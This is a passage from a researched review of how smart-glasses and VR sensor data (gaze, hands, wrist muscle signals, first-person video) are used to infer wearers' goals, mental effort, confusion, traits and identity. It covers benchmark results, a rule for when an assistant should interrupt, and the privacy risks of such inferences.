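| Gaze only | 30.2% | 63.5% | 81.0% |
| Gaze and hands | 58.3% | 75.0% | 93.3% |

The 21 tasks involved seven objects or sets of objects. Someone who knew the object and picked at random from its listed tasks would be right a third of the time, and gaze alone did no better. The comparison is rough, because the language model didn't have the list, but it suggests that gaze identified the object and revealed little about what the participant wanted to do with it. The experiment didn't test hands alone, so it can't show how much they would reveal without gaze.

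None of these results shows how well a system could infer intentions from people who weren't trying to communicate them. Participants miming for a recogniser have good reason to make their movements clear, which someone cooking dinner doesn't have. But a cook can't easily hide what they intend to do, because they need to look at things in order to cook.

### Muscle signals at the wrist

An sEMG wristband detects muscle activity that typically begins tens of milliseconds before the finger visibly moves. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Meta researchers described software that decodes these signals into cursor movements, finger gestures and handwriting, and works for people whose data it wasn't trained on.

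The band detects a command that the wearer's nervous system has already sent to the muscles. In Pacherie's terms, this is close to a motor intention, and it carries almost no information about the plan behind it. The same pinch could answer a call, close a menu or buy a bag of coffee, and software can only determine which by checking what is on the display. The band also cannot detect a decision to buy coffee tomorrow, because that decision produces no muscle signal today.

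Facebook's patent application covers using muscle signals to "anticipate an intent of the user to interact". This fairly describes predicting that the wearer is about to pinch, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the band can detect what the wearer hopes to achieve by pinching. Handwriting is a partial exception because the decoded words may state a plan, although the wearer has chosen to write them.

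### What each signal adds

The signals arrive at different times and answer different questions, which is why combining them helps:

| Signal | When it arrives | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Often half a second before the hand acts | The likely object | What the wearer will do with it, if anything |
| Head | Slightly after the eyes | A rough direction, without an eye tracker | Which object in that direction |
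| Hands | Once the reach begins | The likely action, from movement and grip | The reason for the action |
| Wrist muscles | Just before the fingers move | Finger movements, even out of the cameras' view | The object and the reason |

An assistant that waits to see what the hand does will make fewer mistakes but have less time to help. If the wearer is about to pick up the wrong bottle, a warning based on gaze might come early enough to prevent it, while one based on grip would come too late. But an assistant that acts on gaze will also sometimes warn people about bottles they were only looking at, since one gaze pattern can have many causes.

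### Longer horizons and looser settings

Predictions should get worse the further ahead they reach, because gaze in a practised task usually runs only slightly ahead of the hands. A person filling a kettle may glance at the mug they need next, but has no reason to look at the dishwasher they will load in half an hour. Huang's sandwich experiment shows this effect over 1.8 seconds, during which the correct ingredient's average probability more than doubled. These experiments don't test one predictor at one, ten and sixty seconds ahead in an ordinary home, so they can't show how fast accuracy declines over longer periods.

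There is better evidence that accuracy falls when the setting changes. *Decoding Task From Oculomotor Behavior In Virtual Reality (2020)* used eye movements to predict which of four ways a person was trying to align two cubes. Its model reached an F1 of 0.51 in a cross-user test, which is well above the chance level of 0.25 but low for a choice among four known tasks in a laboratory. Narkar and colleagues describe another model that predicted whether people were lost in a virtual environment. It was less accurate in an environment it hadn't trained on.

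The pace of the task can also change. Narkar's team trained its model on people who made between one and nine selections a minute, then tried it in tasks with 20 to 40, where the base rate of selections was much higher. Wearers move between such settings all day, from a quick search through a drawer to an hour of reading. To predict more than a few seconds ahead, an assistant would first have to recognise what the wearer was doing, and that depends more on the scene and the objects in it than on the last few eye movements.

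## Inferring goals from first-person video and context

A person who stops at a recycling bin with a foam tray in one hand probably wants to know whether the tray can go in. Eye and hand movements might show that the next action involves the tray. To work out the person's question, an assistant would also need to recognise the bin and the material, and hearing the person mutter about it would help. Inferring a person's goal for the next few minutes depends on the whole scene, and often on what they did in the past week.

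### Meta's test of goal inference

Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues tested this ability in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), using a Meta dataset called WAGIBench. They wrote 165 short scripts and had 348 people act them out while wearing Aria glasses, which produced 3,477 usable recordings of about 30 seconds each. Every script has a goal that an assistant could carry out. In one, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin while a different type of object is at hand, and the goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled. About two thirds of the goals are searches. The rest include setting timers, adding to shopping lists, sending messages and playing workout videos.

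The models receive four kinds of input. The glasses supply the first two, video and sound, and software transcribes the sound. The third is the state of seven apps, including calendar, messages and notes, which a language model generated to protect the participants' privacy. The fourth is a text summary of up to five earlier recordings of the same person. If someone has just stepped off an exercise machine, for example, the summary might show that they usually follow a stretching routine after a hard workout. The models do not receive eye-tracking data, although Aria glasses can record it, so the results apply best to camera glasses without an eye tracker.

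In the first test, a model picks the wearer's goal from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The wrong options come from other recordings. When they resembled the right one, people chose correctly 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When they didn't, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. This comparison used 584 questions for which video and sound were enough, because the human raters had trouble reading through the app data and histories.

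In the second test, the model states the goal in its own words. Another language model compares the statement with the scripted goal and gives it 1 if it is very relevant, 0.5 if it is borderline and 0 if it is irrelevant. The highest average was 0.55. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but because borderline goals get half marks, a model whose goals were very relevant 40% of the time and borderline 30% of the time would get the same score.

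Across the full dataset, with all four inputs, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Right choice from four | Average score for its own suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.5% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.5% | 0.25 |

The scores differ so much because the options reveal a lot about the answer. A model that recognises only a recycling bin can still rule out guided meditation. Without options, it has to generate the right kind of goal and get the details right. For instance, it may detect the wearer's interest in a flower but still have to determine whether they want to look it up or send someone a picture of it. The smallest model in the table picked the right option most of the time but rarely produced the right goal without options. Small models matter here because they are the ones that might run on the glasses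 themselves.

The second score could be too harsh, since a wearer might welcome a suggestion that isn't in the script. The judging model can allow for this, and when comparing pairs of suggestions it agreed with human raters 76.8% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. A bigger problem is that the human comparison covers only the multiple-choice test, and a stranger who watched half a minute of video might not average more than 0.55 on the second score either.

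Scripting probably raises both scores. Participants acted out cues that the researchers had written to point to a goal. Raters rejected recordings that strayed from the script, and the team trimmed off-script parts from the rest, which cut 155 hours of video to 29. Scripts give each recording a definite right answer, which recordings of ordinary life lack. But most 30-second stretches of ordinary life don't lead up to a request. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the wearer would start every interaction, and that testing when to act would take many more recordings in which the wearer needs nothing.

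Adding speech, app data or history to the video improved the models' own suggestions by up to 30% on recordings where the added input was relevant. Speech helped most. App data helped less, partly because nearly all of it was irrelevant, and supplying only the relevant entries brought a further gain of up to 12%. An assistant's ability to guess a wearer's goals therefore depends on which apps it can read as well as on its sensors.

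### What gaze adds

*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua et al., 2025) tested whether gaze helps vision-language models understand what a wearer is doing and why. Its benchmark, EgoGazeVQA, has 1,757 questions on about 900 clips from existing eye-tracking datasets. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The models received video frames either alone or with gaze data in one of three forms: coordinates in the text, a red circle on each frame, or a heat map that built up as the eyes moved.

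The heat map worked best for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the top scorer, and raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 66.3%. Coordinates raised it to 65.0% and circles to 63.9%. People scored 83.8%.

| Type of question | Model, plain frames | Model, with heat map | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where things were | 57.1% | 64.3% | 80.7% |
| What came before or after | 45.2% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| Why the wearer did something | 79.3% | 84.3% | 95.2% |
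| Average | 60.5% | 66.3% | 83.8% |

Only the last type is about intention, and the model already did fairly well on it without gaze. Many of the other questions are about gaze itself, such as where the skillet was relative to the wearer's gaze, or what the wearer looked at after picking up a game controller. Gaze data can help answer those without revealing anything about what the wearer wanted. The benefit also varied between models. MiniCPM-o 2.6 rose from 35.9% to 53.7% with the heat map, while GPT-4o mini gained less than two points and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained nothing from coordinates or circles.

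Peng and colleagues' method of producing the questions also favours gaze. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the gaze coordinates and told it to use them when writing the questions, and people then removed the faulty ones. The top-scoring model therefore belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the questions. The reviewers may also have missed some errors. One printed example asks why the wearer used an Allen wrench on an axle nut, and the answer marked correct is that a nearby bicycle was a distraction.

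Using gaze to interpret video can lower accuracy if the software discards everything else in the frame. In *GazeLens for Efficient Egocentric Video Question Answering*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of compressing video for a very small model. They used the benchmark from *StreamGaze* (2025), which asks about past, present and upcoming events. Models tested on that benchmark fell furthest behind people in modelling intent and predicting when to act. Cropping each frame to the point of gaze gave an average accuracy of 39.3%, while a method that ignored gaze and summarised the whole frame reached 48.3%. GazeLens, which shifts its emphasis between the point of gaze and the surroundings depending on the question, reached 53.9%, although it also chose its frames more carefully. On the proactive questions, which most resemble unprompted help, the three methods scored 63.6%, 63.5%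 and 64.5% respectively, so gaze made almost no difference.

These tests all used prerecorded gaze data. In daily use, the eye tracker's calibration drifts, a problem that *GazeAgent* (2026) treats as largely separate from reasoning about gaze. Developers can avoid this problem by using gaze only in training, to teach a model which parts of a scene people attend to. The finished model then needs no eye tracker, so an assistant trained on other people's gaze could run on plain camera glasses.

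The models tested in the two 2025 benchmarks are now old, and newer ones have improved quickly on a related task. *EgoPathBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose a walkable route from a first-person view. On the same 50 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 28.6, GPT-6 Astra 48.7 and people 54.2. If goal inference has improved at a roughly similar pace, much of the 2025 gap has probably closed.

### When to speak up

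An assistant that has guessed a goal still has to decide whether to mention it. Suppose that it is right with probability *p*, that a correct offer is worth *B* to the wearer, and that a wrong interruption costs the wearer *C*. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of speaking is:

pB − (1 − p)C

Speaking is better than silence when this is above zero, which means that pB must exceed C − pC. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives p(B + C) > C, and so:

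p > C / (B + C)

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants in 1999. To put invented numbers on it, say a wearer would pay 20 cents for a timely reminder to buy coffee and 5 cents to be spared a pointless one. The assistant should then speak only if it is more than 20% sure. The threshold moves a long way when the situation changes:

| Situation | B | C | Speak if p exceeds |
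|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee reminder while the wearer stands at the shelf | 20¢ | 5¢ | 20% |
| Coffee reminder while the wearer chops onions | 20¢ | 60¢ | 75% |
| Warning that the stove is still on | $50 | 5¢ | 0.1% |
| Coffee reminder at the shelf, counting a shop's 75¢ commission | 95¢ | 5¢ | 5% |

The first and last rows involve the same wearer, coffee and sensors, but they differ in whose benefit is counted in *B*. The hypothetical detector that was right in 15.5% of its alerts falls between the two thresholds. If the assistant acted on those alerts, then on average the wearer would lose 1.1 cents per offer and the assistant's maker would collect 11.6 cents in commission. If the maker ignored the wearer's costs, its threshold would be zero, and any chance of a sale would justify an interruption.

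The same arithmetic can settle whether to ask first or simply act. Suppose that ordering the coffee without asking is worth 25 cents when it is right, because the wearer doesn't even have to reply, but that an unwanted delivery costs the wearer $2. In cents, acting is better than asking when:

25p − 200(1 − p) > 20p − 5(1 − p)

This works out to a *p* above 97.5%. At 85%, asking gains the wearer about 16 cents on average and acting loses about 9.

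In practice, *p* and *C* are both hard to estimate. A model may assign 60% confidence to offers that turn out right 15% of the time, and the rule then gives the wrong answer even if *B* and *C* were chosen carefully. *C* also varies between interruptions, since the third wrong offer in ten minutes is more irritating than the first.

### Systems that choose their own moment

Benchmarks from 2026 test the decision that WAGIBench left out. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan et al., 2026) introduces EgoServe, a collection of more than 3,000 moments when help would be appropriate, drawn from about 128 hours of first-person video. The ten types of help range from safety alerts to advice about habits that show up only over several days. An offer counts as correct if it is the right type and comes within a margin of the right time, which ranges from 10 to 60 seconds depending on the source of the video.

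GPT-5-mini, working only from the current scene, got an overall F1 of 4.7 out of 100. Gong and colleagues then gave it a memory made up of summaries at several time scales, a network of linked people, objects and events, and an image archive. The combined system, EgoMemo, scored 8.0. On suggestions for improving a routine, it scored 11.8, while GPT-5-mini alone scored zero. This makes sense, because an assistant can't recognise a routine from a single scene. But 8.0 is still very low, and the answer key is uncertain. Gemini drafted the moments in the key from existing annotations and people checked them, so the key reflects what a model and its checkers considered helpful, and the wearers might have disagreed.

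*ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on the narrower task of noticing things that a wearer may need to remember: the text on a label, a tap left running, where the hammer ended up. Every second, the model received the last ten frames and could send a message or stay silent. The best F1 was 19.0%, from Qwen3.6-27B on objects that the wearer had turned on or opened. It caught 26.6% of the moments, and 14.8% of its messages were right. By the rule above, such messages are worth sending on average only if a right one helps at least 5.8 times as much as a wrong one hurts. Inkling-Small caught 79.5% of the moments when useful text was in view, but only 1.9% of its messages were right, so the ratio of help to harm would have to be more than 50.

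These models usually understood the events they detected. In a harder version of the test, where they had to start and stop a tracking tool, they described the outcome correctly in 87.8% of the cases they detected. They had difficulty picking the right moment, and one model started 111 trackers in a clip with seven relevant events. The two proprietary models tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are fairly light, so the strongest models of late 2026 might be more selective.

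Deciding when to speak is much easier when the wearer's goal is known. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for recipes and assembly jobs whose steps it is given in advance. It runs on glasses with a display and uses head and hand movements to detect when the wearer may be starting something new. A vision-language model then identifies which step the wearer has reached and whether the assistant should speak. On recordings of familiar tasks, it judged correctly whether to speak 86.9% of the time, and its rates of missed and false triggers were both below 8%.

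When people wore the glasses and did tasks that the system hadn't trained on, the figure was 75.3%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a general video model that identified the current step only a third of the time still scored 68.4% on the same measure in the full set of real-world trials. This kind of accuracy gives credit for every moment of appropriate silence and F1 does not, so the results can't be ranked against those from EgoServe or ProactEgoMem. The problem is also different, since someone making an unfamiliar dish such as a quesadilla has an obvious goal and wants help often.

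### What wearers thought of the help

Twenty people tried Pro²Assist, and 90% found it useful. Asked about intrusiveness, 55% found the system minimally intrusive, while 20% found its help somewhat lengthy or excessive. Most of these 20% had done the task before. One wanted only a brief reminder of each step and complained that "it still feels intrusive to read through each time". Another was still scooping peanut butter when the glasses announced that the step was over. Under the rule, *B* is smaller and *C* is larger for someone who already knows the recipe, so the same guess can justify speaking to a beginner but not to an expert.

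Wearers forgave mistakes that the system soon corrected. When one participant reached for the cinnamon, the system first predicted the banana slices beside it, then corrected the prediction when the hand closed on the cinnamon.

In *Satori*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared an automatic assistant of the same name with guidance that professional designers had prepared. The assistant uses a scheme of beliefs, desires and intentions that grew out of philosophy like Bratman's. In Satori, a belief is what the wearer knows about the objects and the task, a desire is the task itself, such as making coffee, and an intention is the immediate next step, so "desire" covers much of what Bratman would call a plan. Sixteen people wore a HoloLens 2 headset to make coffee, arrange flowers, clean a room and connect a games console, doing all four tasks with each kind of guidance.

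Participants rated Satori about as highly as the designers' version. Satori scored 5.97 out of 7 for appearing at the right moment, against 5.53 for the designers' version, a difference that could easily be chance. It scored 6.48 against 5.95 for reflecting what participants intended, a difference that is less likely to be chance. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that software can do work that designers now have to repeat for every task. The study had no condition without assistance, so it can't show how much either version helped.

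The ratings are surprisingly good given how often Satori's predictions were wrong. On the team's own recordings, it predicted the wearer's current action correctly 62.5% of the time, falling to 48.4% for one second ahead and 44.4% for three. In early tests, Satori recognised the overall task correctly about 85% of the time, so Li and colleagues limited the effect of errors by making it ask for confirmation before starting any guidance. This follows the rule for cases where acting on a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

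When Satori got a step wrong, participants didn't always press "No". Some carried on in their own way and glanced back occasionally to see whether it had caught up. An assistant that learned only from explicit refusals would undercount its mistakes, and might treat being ignored as a sign that it was right.

Google's Sensible Agent makes a suggestion based on the scene, and the wearer can accept it with a nod, a gesture or a look. In *Sensible Agent*, Du and Lee (2025) compare it with a voice assistant that waits for a request. Ten people used both in twelve simulated situations, such as reading a menu or riding a train. Sensible Agent's average score for mental demand was 21.1 out of 100, against 65.0 for the voice assistant, and people preferred it by 6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. But it was slower, at 28.5 seconds per interaction against 16.4, because it proposed something and then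 waited for an answer. Participants apparently didn't mind the wait if it saved them from working out what to ask.

The simulation may have exaggerated that saving. Participants watched 360-degree videos or moved around staged scenes, with no errands of their own. Thinking up a question for a pretend shopping trip could well be harder than asking one that matters. They also had nothing to lose by nodding to accept a poor suggestion, which in a real shop might have cost them money.

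According to Du and Lee, participants came to see the agent less as a tool and more as a partner. In *Seeing Eye to Eye*, Teng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted an assistant more and finished their tasks faster when it followed their gaze and hands and let them correct what it remembered. Whether this trust is good depends on how often the assistant deserves it. Satori's sessions lasted about two hours and the Pro²Assist recordings averaged under six minutes, so neither was long enough to show whether people who use an assistant for months keep checking its offers or start accepting them all without checking.

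## Inferring mental effort, confusion, traits and identity

An assistant that could estimate how hard the wearer is concentrating could better judge when to stay quiet. The same sensors might also reveal that the wearer is confused by what they are reading, or hint at lasting characteristics such as personality or health. Accuracy varies widely. Guesses about personality are barely better than chance in everyday settings, while a minute or two of movement data can be enough to identify one person among 50,000.

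### Mental effort

*GazeMind* (2026), by researchers at Meta Reality Labs, Northwestern University and the company HarmonEyes, describes a system that estimates mental effort from eye tracking. The team recorded 152 people wearing Aria glasses for about 15 minutes each. Participants solved written reasoning problems, played a fast card game with a partner, and listened for repeats in a string of letters. Every 15 to 30 seconds they rated their effort on a seven-point scale, and the team later grouped the ratings into low, moderate and high. The team used the listening task to calibrate the system to each person and tested it on the other two tasks.

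The system has four modules, which together build a prompt for a language model, GPT-4o. The first turns each second of eye tracking into seven numbers: the average length of fixations, the average length and size of saccades, the shares of time spent in each, the number of blinks, and pupil size. It then rescales each number:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the wearer's value, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation across the people in the database. A pupil score of +2 means the pupil is two standard deviations wider than average. The language model receives a table of these scores for the past five seconds.

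The second module adds rules for the task, because the same eye movements can mean different things in different activities. Participants kept their eyes still for longer on harder reading problems, so the share of time they spent in saccades fell. In the card game, that share rose with effort, presumably because players had more to keep track of. For each task, the software compared gaze at the three effort levels in the training data, and a language model wrote up the differences as rules.

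People's eyes also differ, so the third module uses the listening task to assign each new wearer to one of three groups. One group has large pupils that vary a lot, another has eyes that react very little, and the third blinks about twice as often as the others. If the wearer's eyes react very little, the language model's prompt includes an instruction to treat small changes as meaningful.

The fourth module searches the training data for three stretches of gaze similar to the current one, each labelled with the effort that the person reported. It searches only data from people in the same group doing the same task. It summarises each stretch as 21 numbers, the mean, spread and trend of each of the seven features, and picks the stretches whose numbers are closest to those of the current one. The language model may reject an example that doesn't fit, but otherwise must give the examples priority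 over the rules.

The team tested the system on 46 people whose data it had not used in development. The system identified the right effort level 62.7% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. Seven classifiers trained on the same gaze features scored between 33.2% and 38.1%, so they had learned almost nothing that applied to new people.

| What GPT-4o received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaze table only | 39.6% |
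| Gaze table and task rules | 45.3% |
| Gaze table, rules and wearer's group | 49.1% |
| All of these and three labelled examples | 62.7% |

The labelled examples added 13.6 points, more than the rules and groups combined. The team added the modules in only one order, so the table doesn't isolate the examples' effect. How the software chose and presented the examples also mattered. GPT-4o scored 44.2% when given simpler rules, raw personal baselines and three examples picked by a cruder measure of similarity. A conventional neural network given the full system's context as numbers, including the same examples, scored 45.4%.

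Relying on labelled examples is a problem for everyday use. Before the system could estimate effort during cooking in the same way, someone would have to record people cooking and ask them every half minute how hard they were thinking. Accuracy fell to about 55% when the team used the reading rules for the card game, and was 53% when it used the card game's rules for reading. In those tests, the system still had labelled examples from the task being tested. Without examples, it scored only 49.1% even on tasks it had rules for, so it would probably do worse in a new activity.

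The result also depends heavily on the five-second window. The system scored 51.9% with three seconds of gaze and 56.1% with ten. If the team chose five seconds because it worked best on the test participants, accuracy would probably be lower with new participants.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Each spoken rating covered many seconds of gaze, during which the person's effort could have changed. When the team counted only the moments when people gave a rating, accuracy rose to 65.5%. People also used the scale differently from one another. They reported low effort in 71% of easy trials but high effort in only 45% of hard ones. On average, about 61% of participants gave the same label to trials of the same difficulty, and *GazeMind* suggests this explains why accuracy stops at around 60%.

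The 61% figure can't be a strict limit, because the system already scored 65.0% on reading. Two people may disagree about a puzzle because one of them really finds it harder, and a good enough system could match both of their reports. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026, and a newer one might do better with the same data. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 50.6% and answered in under half a second, which suggests that glasses or a phone might eventually estimate effort without sending gaze data to a server.

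### Confusion

Measuring effort isn't enough to detect confusion, because a reader can concentrate hard on a paragraph they understand or read easily through one they have misunderstood. Danry and colleagues tested their gaze-aware reading assistant on 36 people. Each participant read one short Wikipedia passage with this assistant and another with a text-only one, then discussed each passage aloud with the assistant.

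Every half second, a language model received the view from the glasses with the gaze point marked, along with a close-up, and recorded which word or object the person was looking at. After the person finished reading, the model searched these notes for long looks, returns to earlier sentences and skipped passages, and listed likely difficulties. The comparison was demanding because the text-only assistant received a list of things a reader might find hard in the passage, which an ordinary chatbot would not have had.

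| Measure | Text-only | Gaze-aware | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 88.9% | 96.3% | 0.019 |
| Rated accuracy of the list of difficulties, out of 7 | 4.31 | 5.50 | below 0.001 |
| Defining a term | 77.8% | 83.3% | 0.49 |
| Applying the ideas | 49.1% | 51.9% | 0.67 |

The p-value is how often a difference at least this large would arise if the two assistants were equally good. With three recall questions per passage, the improvement amounts to 104 correct answers out of 108 instead of 96. Readers also said less to the gaze-aware assistant, averaging 57 words instead of 83, perhaps because they didn't have to explain where they were stuck.

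The other measures differed little between the two assistants. Readers did slightly better at defining terms and applying ideas, but both differences could easily be chance. They gave both assistants similar ratings for mental demand, effort, frustration and how much their understanding had improved. With only 36 readers, the study could have missed a modest benefit. For applying ideas, the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point loss to a 16-point gain.

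The accuracy ratings show that the gaze-based lists felt right to readers, which is weaker evidence than an independent test of what had confused them. One participant said, "because it was more specific than the last one, I trusted it". A list that mentions six looks at the word "superdeterminism" may persuade readers even if the word didn't confuse them. When readers saw both kinds of list side by side, 23 of 36 preferred the gaze-based one, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. On the harder passages, readers no longer rated the gaze-based lists as more accurate, probably because most readers struggle in the same places.

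The assistant mistook some readers' careful rereading for struggle, while others had difficulties that weren't tied to a particular word. One reader had not understood how tectonic plates relate to the layer beneath them, and doubted that eye tracking could ever detect this. These mistakes did little harm because the assistant presented its guesses as possibilities and asked before explaining. In early trials, the assistant interrupted people while they read, which frustrated them even when it had found a real difficulty, so the team postponed all help until the end of the passage.

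### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits*, tried to infer these traits from the gaze of 42 people who walked across a university campus and bought something at a shop. Each recording lasted about 12 minutes. For each trait, the software predicted whether a person it had not been trained on was in the low, middle or high third, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

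Hoppe and colleagues predicted personality traits from gaze, with F1 scores of 40% to 49% on four traits and 31% on openness. They conclude that gaze carries information about personality but that the predictions are not yet accurate enough for practical use. The predictions also changed with what people were doing. Those based on walking and those based on shopping had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.63, even though personality is supposed to be the same in both settings.

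*AI can see you* (Tsigeman, Zemliak and colleagues, 2024) applied the same gaze features to 30 adolescents visiting an interactive museum. The successful predictions scored between 34% and 48%, but for a different set of traits, which now included openness but not conscientiousness. The team tried eight algorithms on eight traits in three versions of the recording. With 192 attempts, some would beat chance by luck. The team counted a trait as predictable only if at least two algorithms succeeded, but this is a weak safeguard because all the algorithms used data from the same 30 people.

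The more recent *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (He, McKay and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look far stronger, with F1 scores of 73% to 78% for 25 people browsing a museum's collection on a tablet. However, each person's recording was cut into segments, and segments from the same person went into both the training and the test data. Software trained on someone's gaze, along with the fact that they scored high on neuroticism, could therefore classify their test segments correctly by recognising that person, without learning anything about personality in general.

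| Study | People | Setting | Same people in training and test | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppe and colleagues | 42 | Errand on a campus | – | 31–49% |
| Tsigeman and colleagues | 30 | Museum visit | – | Up to 48% |
| He and colleagues | 25 | Tablet at a desk | 73–78% | 63–74% |

He and colleagues also tested their model on people it had not been trained on, and the scores fell to between 63% and 74%, still well above chance. But each test group had only about five people, and the standard deviation between groups was 25 points for conscientiousness. The sample is too small to show whether the method works better than the earlier ones or whether the task suited these particular people.

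*The way we look at an image or a webpage* (Le Bras, Allibe and Doré-Mazars, 2024), a larger study of 91 people, found that conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism correlated with how participants explored images and web pages, but did not try to predict individuals' traits. Extraversion showed no such correlation, although it was the trait that Hoppe's software predicted best. Only agreeableness and neuroticism showed some link to gaze in all four studies, and in the museum study the link with neuroticism appeared consistently only while participants were walking to and from the museum.

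### Health and sexual interest

Lists of what gaze can reveal often include more than personality. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that linked fixations to neurological conditions, emotions, preferences and cultural background. The studies were all done outside virtual reality. A link between gaze and a condition across a group also doesn't mean that glasses could diagnose an individual wearer.

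Some clinical results are nevertheless good. In 2023 Warren Jones and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that a test based on where young children looked during videos of social scenes correctly classified 71% of those whom specialists diagnosed with autism and 81% of the rest. The 475 children were all at specialist clinics, where nearly half received the diagnosis. Every child also watched videos chosen for the purpose, whereas a wearer walking round a supermarket sees no such standard material.

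The same caution applies to sexual interest. In 2012 the psychologists Gerulf Rieger and Ritch Savin-Williams showed people erotic videos and found that, on average, their pupils widened in line with their stated orientation, most clearly in men. An app could imitate this experiment by controlling what a headset displays. Glasses worn on the street would have to separate this small response from the much larger changes caused by light, and the wearer might look at a stranger for a long time only because of an unusual coat.

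Camera glasses can reveal personal facts about the wearer even without an eye tracker. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) describes how the hands in first-person video can reveal the wearer's gender, race and age, and how the surroundings can reveal their location. Someone who also has footage from another camera could match the two to identify the wearer.

### Identity from movement

People can also be recognised by how they move. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, used public recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks with a controller in each hand. The recordings tracked the position and angle of the head and hands, but not the eyes. The researchers trained software on five minutes of each player's movement, then tested whether it could pick that player out of the whole group from a different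 session.

The system identified the correct player 94.3% of the time from 100 seconds of movement, 73.2% from ten seconds and 48.5% from two. Random guessing would be right about once in 55,541 attempts. Frequent players were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because practice makes people's movements more consistent. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% for those with 100 or more recordings.

The software needed more than body size to tell the players apart. Distinguishing 55,541 people takes about 15.8 bits of information. Nair and colleagues estimate that the eight most useful measurements, which mostly reflect height and arm length, supply about 12 bits, enough to distinguish some 4,000 people. To distinguish the rest, the software needed the players' individual ways of swinging at a block.

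Identifying people is easier in Beat Saber in one respect, because everyone performs the same action thousands of times. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) cites a study in which software identified 232 people in a virtual classroom with 70% accuracy. Smart glasses usually record head movement without precise hand positions, and their wearers do many different things, so the Beat Saber figures don't directly apply to them.

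### Joining scattered moments into a profile

The company behind an assistant rarely needs to identify users by their movements, because they have signed in. Such identification matters more when others receive the data. In a multiplayer game, movement data goes to the game's developer, the server and the other players, whose headsets need it to draw each person's avatar.

Suppose someone plays a game under a nickname and later visits a virtual shop without an account. A company with recordings of both sessions can compare the movements, conclude that they came from one person, and store whatever each session revealed in the same file. If the person gives their name in any later session, the company can attach it to the whole file, including what it recorded while they thought they were anonymous. Adding noise to the motion data or filtering it can make this matching harder.

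Combining sessions from the same person also makes weak guesses more accurate. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about 50 personal attributes and tried to infer the answers from their movements. They divided the players into two equal-sized groups for each attribute, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and tested the software on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. The software used the first 1,024 frames of each recording, or roughly 7 to 17 seconds, and averaged its guesses over 100 recordings of the same person.

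| Attribute | From one recording | From 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| Age | 64.9% | 78.3% |
| Income | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Substance use | 55.9% | 64.0% |
| Any mental disability | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| Any physical disability | 54.5% | 62.0% |
| Political orientation | 52.0% | 58.0% |

Software can infer almost nothing about a player's income from one recording, but from 100 recordings it guesses correctly 68.8% of the time. If each guess were right 55% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of 100 guesses would be right about 84% of the time. The software does worse than that because someone who moves like a typical high earner, but isn't one, will mislead it in every session.

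Nair and colleagues found better-than-chance results for 41 of the 50 attributes (p < 0.05). With 50 tests, two or three would pass that threshold by luck, and political orientation barely passed it. For some numerical attributes, the team also left out people in the middle of the range, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in a real population. The software may also have inferred some attributes indirectly. Age affects how people move and is related to marital status and employment, so a model that detects age can guess at the other two. Indirect inference would be enough for a company that wanted only a better-than-even guess, but it would mislabel an older person who had never married.

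One evening's data might suggest that a wearer is tired, but a record of several months of evenings might also suggest a regular night shift, a new baby or an illness. An assistant could keep such a record without motion matching if it stored its estimates under the wearer's account.

### Harm from right and wrong guesses

A correct inference can harm people by exposing something they had decided not to share. Maynard and colleagues describe an app that shows cues about debt relief or dieting, detects who looks at them for unusually long, and uses this to target advertisements at people with money troubles or worries about their bodies. Wearers can't easily avoid looking at such cues, so they have less control over what they reveal than if they were asked directly.

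Someone who looked at the debt advert because a friend was in trouble would be treated the same way. The base rate matters here too. Suppose that 10% of headset owners have a physical disability and that a model correctly classifies 62% of those who have one and 62% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 owners, it would correctly flag 62 of the 100 disabled people, miss the other 38, and wrongly flag 342 of the 900 who are not disabled. About 85% of the people it flagged would not be disabled.

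Advertisers can profit from guesses this poor because showing an advert to the wrong person costs them little. An insurer or employer could use the same guess to turn someone away, and that person would suffer most of the harm if it was wrong.

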